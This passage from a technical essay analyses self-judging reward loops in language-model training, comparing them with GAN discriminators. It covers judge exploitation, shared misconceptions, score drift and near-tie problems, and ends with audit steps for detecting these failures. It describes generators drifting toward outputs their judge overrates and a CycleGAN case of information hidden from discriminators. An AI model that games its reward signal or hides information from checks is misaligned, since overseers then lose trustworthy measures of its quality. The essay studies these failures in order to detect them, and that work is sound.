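Real discriminators fall short of this ideal. StyleGAN's droplet artifacts appeared in most of its images and in no photographs, so an ideal discriminator would have scored images containing them near zero. But a GAN at least trains its judge to reject the generator's exploits, unlike plain self-rewarding. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% while accuracy remained flat.

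Some developers train the judge alongside the generator. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that scores its own outputs on tasks that programs can't easily check. Reinforcement learning improves the model as both generator and judge, using a small, varied set of human annotations. This could correct an exploit if the annotations include examples of it, but nothing automatically trains the judge to reject a new one. The developers describe the resulting scores as highly robust, though Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the report doesn't cover whether the scores are calibrated.

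## Errors the generator and the judge share

A language model that has learned a wrong fact will tend to state it when it answers and accept it when it judges. This shared error exists before the first update, and the reward strengthens it from the start. Judge exploitation, by contrast, develops during training, as the generator drifts towards outputs that the judge overrates.

How much harm it does depends on how readily the judge accepts wrong answers compared with right ones. For a single question, let a be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If training keeps only the accepted answers, the accuracy among them is

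$$a_{\text{kept}} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Keeping only the answers the judge accepts raises accuracy only if the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose the generator answers correctly 30% of the time. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the accuracy of the kept answers to 56%. If the judge has the same misconception as the generator, it might accept 40% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, and the accuracy of the kept answers falls to 16%. The same judge can raise accuracy on most questions and lower it on a few, so good average accuracy doesn't rule out shared errors.

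### Why an ordinary GAN is less exposed

A GAN's judge has its own weights, so it does not automatically share the generator's flaws. Even if it scores a flawed output too highly at first, its opposing loss and the real data in every batch push it to lower the score of anything the generator overproduces.

In practice, discriminators miss some flaws, such as the droplets in StyleGAN's images, but their loss never rewards them for approving a flaw. Plain self-rewarding has none of these protections after the seed stage. One relative of the GAN shows what can happen when two separate networks train to lower the same loss.

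### Hidden information in CycleGAN's maps

CycleGAN, introduced in 2017, translates one kind of image into another without needing matched pairs for training. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and a second, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. F and G also train together to reduce a cycle-consistency loss:

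$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

The loss is low when a photograph converted to a map and back closely matches the original. It is meant to make the map depict the same place as the photograph.

Chu and colleagues studied a network, F, that turns aerial photographs into maps, and another, G, that turns the maps back into photographs. The reconstructed photographs were almost identical to the originals, even though the maps should lack details needed for an exact reconstruction, such as the colours of roofs and the positions of trees. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the map appeared solid grey there. When they increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. F had encoded the missing details in this pattern, and G had learned to decode them.

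Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in the faint pattern rather than the visible roads and buildings.

As training continued, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make G produce a photograph the researchers had chosen. Chu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that G was cooperating with F. The discriminators were trained against both generators and on real images throughout, but they did not prevent a signal this faint.

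The comparison with language models is loose. F and G developed their code during training, whereas an error shared by a language model's generator and judge exists before that training starts. The reconstructed photographs were also accurate, because the loss compared them with real ones. The cases are similar in that the hidden pattern lowered the loss for both F and G, so training did not push either one to correct the other.

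CycleGAN's problem also has a simpler remedy. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) adds a filter that removes fine detail from generated microscope images of cell nuclei. Another network, which learns to outline nuclei, performed better when trained on the filtered images. The filter works because the hidden signal is separate from the visible content. A false statement is part of an answer's content, so no filter can remove it and leave the content intact.

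### Measuring a self-confirming loop

When a language model rewards its own majority answer, a confident mistake earns a high reward, which makes the model more confident in it. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, propose three measures of this process. For each of N sampled answers, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training and $r_i^*$ the reward the answer deserves, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $\tilde r_i$ be the reward that the model which wrote the answer would have assigned from its own samples alone. The first two measures are

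$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

Noise is the average error in the reward. Coupling is 1 when the reward depends entirely on the model's own outputs, as in plain majority voting, and falls as the reward depends more on other information.

The third measure compares two kinds of error. FP is the average amount of undeserved reward, FN is the average amount of deserved reward that is missing, and p is the share of correct answers:

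$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second term is the ratio expected if errors were equally likely for right and wrong answers. A negative imbalance means the errors lean towards over-reward.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers contain the same mistake, three are right, and one contains a different mistake. The table compares majority voting with a softer rule that rewards each answer by its share of the samples.

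| Answer | Samples | Deserved reward | Reward from majority vote | Reward from share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common mistake | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Right answer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Majority voting gives the wrong reward to all six samples with the common mistake and all three right answers, so the noise rate is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. It would have been zero if the majority had been right, so the noise rate can vary greatly from one question to the next.

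The softer rule reduces the noise to 0.58, but GRPO still makes the right answers less likely because each gets a reward of 0.3, below the average of 0.46.

The imbalance is harder to interpret. For the majority vote in this example it is 0.3/0.6 − 0.3/0.7, or +0.07, although the undeserved reward is twice the missing reward. Majority voting can never produce a negative value on a single question with a wrong majority, so the lean towards over-reward appears only when the imbalance is computed across questions. If we add a second question that the model gets right nine times out of ten, the vote makes no errors on it and FN/FP remains 0.5, but overall accuracy rises to 60% and the imbalance becomes 0.5 − 1.5, or −1.

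To separate the effects of the three quantities, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems, starting with correct rewards and corrupting them in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Strong coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when it was wrong.

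### Adding a second model to the vote

Their remedy, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), pools the answers of several models. The main experiment used two models, each contributing eight of the 16 samples per question. The reward mixes the pooled majority vote with each answer's share of the pool, and the vote counts for more when the pool is confident. RLER also trains on fewer of the majority answers when confidence is low. Each model learns from a different part of the question set, which keeps the two from becoming too similar. After training, a standard procedure merges their weights into one model.

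Adding a second model helps if its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose the second model answers the question above correctly 60% of the time and makes the common mistake only 20% of the time. When the two models' answers are pooled, the right answer has a 45% share and the common mistake has 40%, so the right answer is chosen. If the second model tends to make the same mistake as the first, pooling won't correct it.

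Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems and tested it on six sets of competition-style mathematics problems. The table gives averages as percentages.

| Reward | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's own written verdicts | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the samples | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
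| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Correct answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training with correct answers. It reduced coupling on questions where the majority answer was wrong and left it near 1 where the majority was right. But the value in the last column ended two points below where it started, so the model still lost some of the right answers it could produce before.

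When the pooled majority was wrong, RLER's selection of answers reduced the noise rate from 65.5% to 50.5%, so about half of the reward was still wrong. The selection kept almost as many answers on these questions (11.3 of 16) as it did when the majority was right (12.0). Both models started from the same base model, and a misconception they inherited from it will usually win the pooled vote too.

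Models from different companies are more independent, though not completely. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same items at over twice the rate expected by chance. If each were wrong on 10% of items, both would be wrong on 1% by chance, and on 2% at twice that rate. The second model would still be a useful check, because it would correctly answer about 80% of the items the first got wrong.

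### When a model prefers its own answer

Language models used as judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models, which is harmless if their own answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, with each pair shown in both orders. The analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

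Strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

These figures are compatible because the strong model was seldom the one in error. If its own answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs and it always recognises those, it picks its own answer 96 times correctly. In the other four pairs, it picks its own wrong answer about 3.4 times. It therefore chooses itself about 99.4 times, and 96.6% of those choices are correct. On harder problems the model gives more wrong answers, so a smaller share of its choices of itself is correct, even if it still picks its own wrong answers 86% of the time.

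Chen and colleagues also found that models that answer more accurately judge more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. This supports using strong models as judges, but it also suggests that a model judges its own output most reliably on the tasks where it makes the fewest mistakes. The 86% came from judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. Reasoning first reduced the harmful preference in every model tested on mathematics and factual knowledge, and models trained to reason at length showed it least.

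A judge might prefer its own wrong answer because it recognises the style or because it would give the same answer again. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tried to remove the style cue. In their tests, models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave a short reason, and then judged their own answers against other models'. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest, chose its own answer in 73% of comparisons but should have chosen it in 66%.

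When a judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two words in it with synonyms led the judge to choose the right answer more often. Mistral-Small-24B chose it 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%, and GLM-4.5-Air improved from 60.6% to 63.9%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. But over all cases, including those where the judge's own answer was right, some models became less accurate. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8%.

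Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The harmful preference grew, though it should have disappeared if style had been the only cause. With the styles matched, the judge chose the answer whose content it agreed with, an effect Mahbub and Feng call "shared belief".

Style still mattered when the researchers swapped the explanations attached to the two answers in another test. The three stronger models chose the competitor's correct answer more often when it came with their own explanation. They may have recognised their own writing or found their own arguments more convincing.

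The paraphrasing experiment is the closest to a self-judging loop. When a model ranks four of its own responses, all four have the same author and much the same style, so a preference for its own writing can't affect the ranking, but the model can still agree with what a response says. Hiding authorship therefore helps when a model judges its competitors, but it would do little for a loop like that of Yuan and colleagues.

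### When judging is easier than answering

The case for self-judging is that recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one. Checking a solved Sudoku, for example, takes much less time than solving it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this advantage as the generation-verification gap. The researchers sampled 128 answers per question, had the model judge each one, and subtracted the accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of those the judge favoured. The gap is $a_{\text{kept}} - a$ from the formula above, averaged over questions.

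On mathematics problems, the gap was positive for most medium and large models. With a suitable judging method, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute. With nearly all methods, the smallest models gained nothing. The results for Qwen-2 models on two other tasks were less expected. All figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Gain from self-judging | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from self-judging |
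|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Only the largest model could check 4-by-4 Sudoku solutions well enough to benefit from judging its own, and its accuracy nearly tripled. On trivia, even the largest model gained almost nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that answering a trivia question and checking the answer both depend on having learned the fact. A model can check a Sudoku solution using only the rules, so it can reject its own wrong solution without knowing the right one.

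Davidson and colleagues reached a more favourable result for facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. Later training on unrelated facts also damaged recognition less than recall.

The difference may come from whose mistakes the model had to reject. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If those rates held for its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the incorrect scores were altered versions of the real ones, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject, because it already found them plausible enough to give.

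Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition can stay wrong after recall has been corrected. When they replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training text contained the new fact but no statement that the old one was false. A self-judge with this flaw would keep rewarding the outdated answer whenever the generator produced it.

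The advantage from judging also shrinks when a model trains repeatedly on answers it selected itself. In experiments by Song and colleagues, it fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With many samples per question, the chance that at least one was right also fell. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

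### Training the judge as well

If the judge improves during training, it might reject mistakes it once accepted. URPO's results show how much this improvement depends on labelled data. The judging score of 85.15 on RewardBench came from a run that used known rankings and checkable reasoning problems but no open-ended prompts, the only prompts for which the model's own judgement sets the reward. A run with open-ended prompts and known rankings but no reasoning problems scored 84.70.

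When Lu and colleagues removed the labelled rankings and kept the other two kinds of data, the score fell to 62.39. The untrained model had scored 57.22, so joint training without labelled rankings improved the judge only slightly. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs human preference data before it can usefully judge itself. Their full method starts with 100 steps that use only labelled rankings and checkable problems.

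In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the judge with no outside information. Qwen3-8B wrote four answers to each prompt and compared every pair four times, giving 24 verdicts. An answer's reward depended on how many comparisons it won, with an adjustment for length. Each verdict earned a reward if it agreed with the overall ranking from all 24.

The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the reward for judging, it reached only 54.50%, so training the judge clearly contributed. The consistency reward can remove random errors, such as a verdict that changes when the same pair comes up again, but it cannot correct errors the judge makes every time. If all 24 verdicts favour the answers with the same false claim, they all agree with the ranking and earn the full reward.

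Ou and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts with correct labels, and their evaluators were other language models, which may accept some of the same mistakes. Their tasks were summaries, stories and general questions, where much of a judge's unreliability may well be random. The gain is good evidence that consistency helps on these tasks, but it doesn't show how the method handles false beliefs.

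### What the theoretical guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n grows, and the influence of the initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. The central quantity is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

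Here y*(x) is the model's most probable response to prompt x, which the paper calls "optimal". κ is 10 if the model gives this response a probability of 10% on every prompt, and 1 if the probability is always 100%.

The analysis assumes that the model class contains the ideal solution to each training objective. It also assumes that the probability of the favourite response stays above some minimum on every prompt and in every round, and that the favourite always leads the runner-up by a positive margin. A model counts as failing on a prompt when it gives its own favourite a probability of at most 1/2. Neither the assumptions nor this definition of failure depends on whether the favourite is correct.

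If we treat each of its three answers as a single response, the question with the common mistake meets the conditions on confidence and margin. The mistake has a probability of 60%, so it already counts as a success, and it is twice as likely as the right answer. With β = 1 in the formula from the first section, one exact update squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the mistake to 78% and lowers the right answer from 30% to 20%. The question's contribution to κ improves from 1.67 to 1.28.

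The assumptions therefore allow shared errors, and by the theorem's measure a model improves when it becomes more certain of one. The theorem would guarantee correctness only with the added assumption that the initial model's most likely response is already right on nearly every prompt.

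## Loss of a usable reward signal

A generator can learn from a judge only if the judge scores some outputs higher than others. In a GAN, these differences in score can disappear because the discriminator becomes so good that it rejects everything the generator produces. In a self-judging loop, the usual cause is a judge that approves nearly everything.

### A discriminator that rejects everything

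A discriminator first computes an unrestricted number a, called the logit, and then squeezes it into a probability, D = σ(a), with the logistic function. The generator's gradient passes through a. For the original generator loss, log(1 − D), and the alternative that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, −log D, the derivatives are

$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1-D) = -D, \qquad \frac{d}{da}\big(-\log D\big) = -(1-D)$$

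| Probability D that a generated sample is real | Size of gradient, original loss | Size of gradient, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains that a classifier's loss is meant to go flat once the classifier is right. The original generator loss is the same function with its sign reversed, so it also goes flat when the classifier is right, which is when the generator is failing. The alternative generator loss goes flat only when the generator has succeeded.

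This fixes only one factor in the gradient. Another is how the logit changes when a sample changes slightly, which gives the direction in which to move the sample. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed why this factor can vanish too. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of pixel values, and so do the outputs of a generator that starts from, say, 100 random numbers. Two such slices almost never coincide, just as two curves drawn at random in a plane meet only at isolated points. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and its output is constant around almost every real or generated image.

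The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close together the two slices lie, so the GAN objective with an optimal judge stays at zero while the generator's images improve. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved a bound for judges that are nearly perfect. If the discriminator's values and slopes differ from the perfect one's by less than ε, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

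$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

where M limits how strongly the generator's outputs respond to its weights. At an ε of 0.01, the gradient is at most about 1% of M.

To test this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator that produced the best images. Within 4,000 steps, the gradient of the original loss had shrunk by a factor of up to 100,000.

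With the alternative loss, −log D, the gradient grew instead and became noisier, and the updates clearly made the images worse. The size of this gradient is the slope of D divided by D. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are close to zero, so small errors in either can produce a huge update in an arbitrary direction. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the updates have infinite variance if the two errors are independent random noise, an assumption they consider too strong. GRPO has a similar weakness, because it also divides by a number that can approach zero.

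### A judge that approves everything

A language model's reward is just a number attached to a finished answer, and no gradient passes through the judge. The flatness of the judge around a single answer therefore doesn't matter. What matters is how much the scores differ between the answers the generator might give. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

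where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. If every answer gets the same score, r − r̄ is zero and so is the gradient. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient is also close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the reward is small, whether the average reward is high or low. A judge that gives every answer 5 out of 5 is as uninformative as one that gives every answer 0.

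Models that judge their own outputs tend to give high scores, since they often accept their own wrong answers even before training. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write plans for programming problems, and a frozen model turned the plans into programs. When another version of the same Qwen2.5 model judged the plans, it gave 95.5% of them the top score, and the average was 0.990 out of 1. If the scores were independent, 69% of groups of eight plans would receive only top scores.

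Training with this judge gave an average score of 51.6% on four programming benchmarks, slightly below the 52.3% from training on test results alone. Han and colleagues blame the judge's poor calibration, but the benchmark result doesn't establish this, because a version with a specially trained reward model also scored 51.6% when the reward didn't depend on whether a plan had helped the frozen model.

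A judge can be accurate on a standard test and still fail to provide a usable reward signal. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges on groups of four answers saved late in training. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had done well on a fixed set of answers gave nearly constant scores within every group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge distinguished more between the answers, and the generator trained with it was the best in the comparison. The check covered only eight groups per judge. Size was probably not the cause, since a different kind of 8-billion-parameter judge also kept more variation in its scores.

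### Ties and near ties in GRPO

The table shows the advantages that GRPO gives to three groups of eight answers when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight.

| Scores | Advantage of the highest-scoring answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| All eight get 4.90 | 0 | 0 |
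| Seven get 4.90, one gets 4.91 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| Seven get 1, one gets 5 | +2.47 | −0.35 |

In the first group the standard deviation is zero, and a small constant in the denominator makes the result zero instead of undefined. The model learns nothing from these answers, even if some are right and others wrong. In the collapse under majority voting, the scores are equal because the answers are the same, but here the answers may still vary, so a better judge could restart the learning.

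The second and third groups produce identical updates, although the difference in score is 400 times larger in the third. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) points out that this holds for any difference, however small. The squares of the eight advantages add up to 7 unless all the scores are equal, so a near tie has as much weight in training as a clear success among failures.

Near ties are harmful when the differences between scores are mostly noise. Suppose a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Its scores would mostly reflect real differences on a prompt where the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, but mostly noise on a prompt where that figure is only 0.02.

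- On the first prompt, differences in quality account for 99% of the variance in the scores.
- On the second, they account for 4%, so the advantages are almost entirely noise.

GRPO nevertheless gives both prompts equal weight. Without the division, the second prompt's squared advantages would total only about 1% of the first's.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. This is expected because, with eight answers scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation can only be zero or between 0.35 and 0.53. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, an option discussed in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, also stops near ties from counting as much as large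 differences.

Adding artificial failures to a tied group makes the advantages nonzero again, but the model still cannot learn which answer is best, because all the tied answers get the same advantage. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works through a group in which every answer earned a reward of 1. With eight such answers, adding one zero gives each an advantage of +0.33, and adding eight zeros gives each +0.97. The paper reports that larger advantages do not lead to better performance. With a self-judge, these advantages would also reinforce any wrong answers that the judge had approved.

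### Finer scores

Some ties come from the scoring scale. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the five-point scoring of Yuan and colleagues on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. Mistral-7B scored the better answer higher in only 17% of cases. Random guessing would give 50%, so most of these failures were probably ties, which count as errors.

Garg and colleagues instead asked the model whether a single answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score. Accuracy rose to 78% for Mistral-7B and from 50% to 78% for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the gain came from choosing prompts for each type of task. With mismatched prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 58%.

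A judge can also compare the answers directly. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that models scoring translations one at a time often gave the top score to translations of clearly different quality. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the whole group together, it put 70% of pairs in the right order, up from 56%. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, its accuracy rose from 51% to 89%. Part of the improvement comes from breaking ties, because *GRRM* counts a tie as an error unless the reference ranking has one.

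If answers are equally good, a comparison that forces a ranking rewards some of them by chance. *ArenaRL* (2026) argues that as a generator improves, its answers often become so close in quality that a judge scoring them separately is swayed by their length or by randomness in its own sampling. The paper proposes a tournament of pairwise comparisons, which can average out random errors but not misconceptions that the judge shares with the generator.

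### Score drift in Meta-Rewarding

Training the judge on its own verdicts can make the scores less informative. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added a third role to the self-rewarding loop, the meta-judge, which compares two written judgements of the same response and picks the more accurate one. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played all three roles.

In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each response 11 times on the five-point scale. The researchers averaged the 11 scores because single scores often produced ties. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of responses and, in the first two rounds, on pairs of judgements that the meta-judge had ranked.

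The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without judge training reached 35.5%. After two rounds, excluding ties, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 72% of the pairs it had selected itself, compared with 60% for the untrained judge. By the fourth round the figures were 79% and 78%, so the advantage on this test had almost disappeared.

The scores had also drifted upwards. Wu and colleagues had each version of the judge score responses from the original model, and the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds. Because the responses all came from the same model, the rise reflects the judge scoring higher rather than better answers. The gap between the average and the maximum shrank from 0.9 points to less than 0.3.

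The meta-judge's preferences explain the drift. It picked the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. DPO then made generous judgements more likely. The share of comparisons in which the meta-judge picked the first judgement also rose, from 44% to 68%. Wu and colleagues report that this position bias hindered further improvement in the third round, and that the generous scoring made the judge less able to tell responses apart.

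As its scores drifted upward, the judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole points. The fractions preserved some differences near the top of the scale, but the loop had nothing like a GAN discriminator's loss to pull the scores back down.

### Preferred and rejected answers that grow alike

The contrast between answers can shrink even with an unchanging judge, because the generator's worst answers improve along with its best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a self-rewarding loop with Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini scored the preferred and rejected answers from each round, so that changes in the model's own judging could not affect the result. The gap between the two scores shrank ninefold over four rounds. The model's internal representations of the two answers also grew more alike,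 as measured by the cosine similarity of its last-layer features.

The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this could slow learning:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big)$$

The term r̂ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does. The last bracket is the update that makes the preferred answer more likely minus the update that makes the rejected answer more likely. If the answers are nearly identical, the two updates cancel.

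Wang and colleagues present a proof that the bracket approaches zero as the internal representations converge. The proof treats text as continuous, but real text is discrete. Two paraphrases can have similar representations but different words, and DPO would still raise the probability of one relative to the other. The more realistic danger is therefore that the update follows differences in wording that have little to do with quality, much as GRPO's does in a near tie.

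The signal also had not vanished in their experiment. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 kept rising, from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. Part of the ninefold fall may come from the five-point scale, because two good answers cannot score far apart on it.

Their remedy takes the two answers in a pair from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
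2. The current model's best answer is the preferred one. The rejected one is the lowest-scoring answer from either model, which is often from the original.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above its own best, that answer becomes the preferred one.
5. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the next round begins.

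Each round of this method needs two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Before self-rewarding | Ordinary self-rewarding | Past and future pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 18.1 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5 | 27.6 | 35.2 |
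| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.8 | 32.9 | 33.7 |

The gain nearly disappeared for the largest model. Llama-3.1-8B reached 29.1% in four rounds with rejected answers from the past but no future model, so the future model mainly reduced the number of rounds needed. A better judge helped about as much as the new pairing. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 28.9% with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, and combining that judge with the new pairing reached 35.4%.

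A similar idea had already helped GANs that generate text, where discriminators often reject every sentence. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, rewarded a generator when its new sentence beat one of its earlier ones, which is much easier than passing for human writing. On artificial 20-word sentences, a combined measure of errors in quality and variety fell to 14.3. Three earlier text GANs scored about 15.0, no better than training without a discriminator.

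The two methods define "better" differently. Zhou and colleagues trained their discriminator on real sentences throughout, while the pairs in Temporal Self-Rewarding depend on the model's own scores. If the generator has learned a trick that its judge overrates, the original model's answers will mostly lack it. Pairing old answers with new ones then gives DPO a clear contrast that favours the trick.

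### A critic that learns shortcuts

A judge can also stop being useful because it separates real from generated outputs by the wrong features. *TraceForge* (Yan Wang, 2026) trained a generator to write the reasoning that leads to a given answer, in the style of the Qwen models, and a critic to distinguish the generator's output from genuine Qwen reasoning. Within a few hundred steps, the first critic, which was smaller than the generator, had learned shortcuts that worked well on unseen pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from.

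A critic might learn to recognise generated text by one habitual phrase. Its accuracy would be high, but it would reject good and bad reasoning alike whenever they contained the phrase. Such a critic is more like the perfect discriminator of Arjovsky and Bottou than a judge that approves everything.

Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator and stopped the critic's initial training once it gave the genuine text a probability 0.2 higher than the generated text. After that, Wang trained the two against each other for five rounds. A separate model, GPT-6.1-SOL, estimated how likely each piece of reasoning was to be genuine. Its average estimate for the generator's reasoning rose from 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for genuine Qwen reasoning.

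The report on the small critic is an anecdote without measurements, and Wang doesn't compare critics of different sizes under the same stopping rule. A larger critic can learn shortcuts too, so the early stop may have mattered as much as the size. The critic's high accuracy on unseen pairs did not reveal the problem. In RARO, by contrast, the failure was visible because the critic ended up calling every comparison a tie.

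## How to detect each failure during training

A GAN's training losses are a poor guide to image quality. Each network's loss depends on the current strength of the other, so a falling generator loss can mean better images or a weaker judge. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) plots both losses for a GAN trained on faces, and the curves oscillate without showing whether the model is improving.

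The reward in a self-judging loop can be more misleading because it tends to keep rising, so anyone who waits for it to level off will stop training too late. When He and colleagues trained a model using majority votes, the reward climbed while accuracy fell. Separate judges can cause the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak judge, its score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of what it had gained, but the judge's reward was still at or near its highest.

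### Labelled problems that training never uses

The most direct test for judge exploitation and shared error compares the judge's verdicts with correct answers. Zhou calls this a hidden-anchor audit:

1. Before training, set aside problems with known answers. Keep the answers out of every prompt and every reward.
2. At each checkpoint, have the model answer the problems and judge its own answers.
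3. Log the judge's pass rate, the true accuracy, and the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts.

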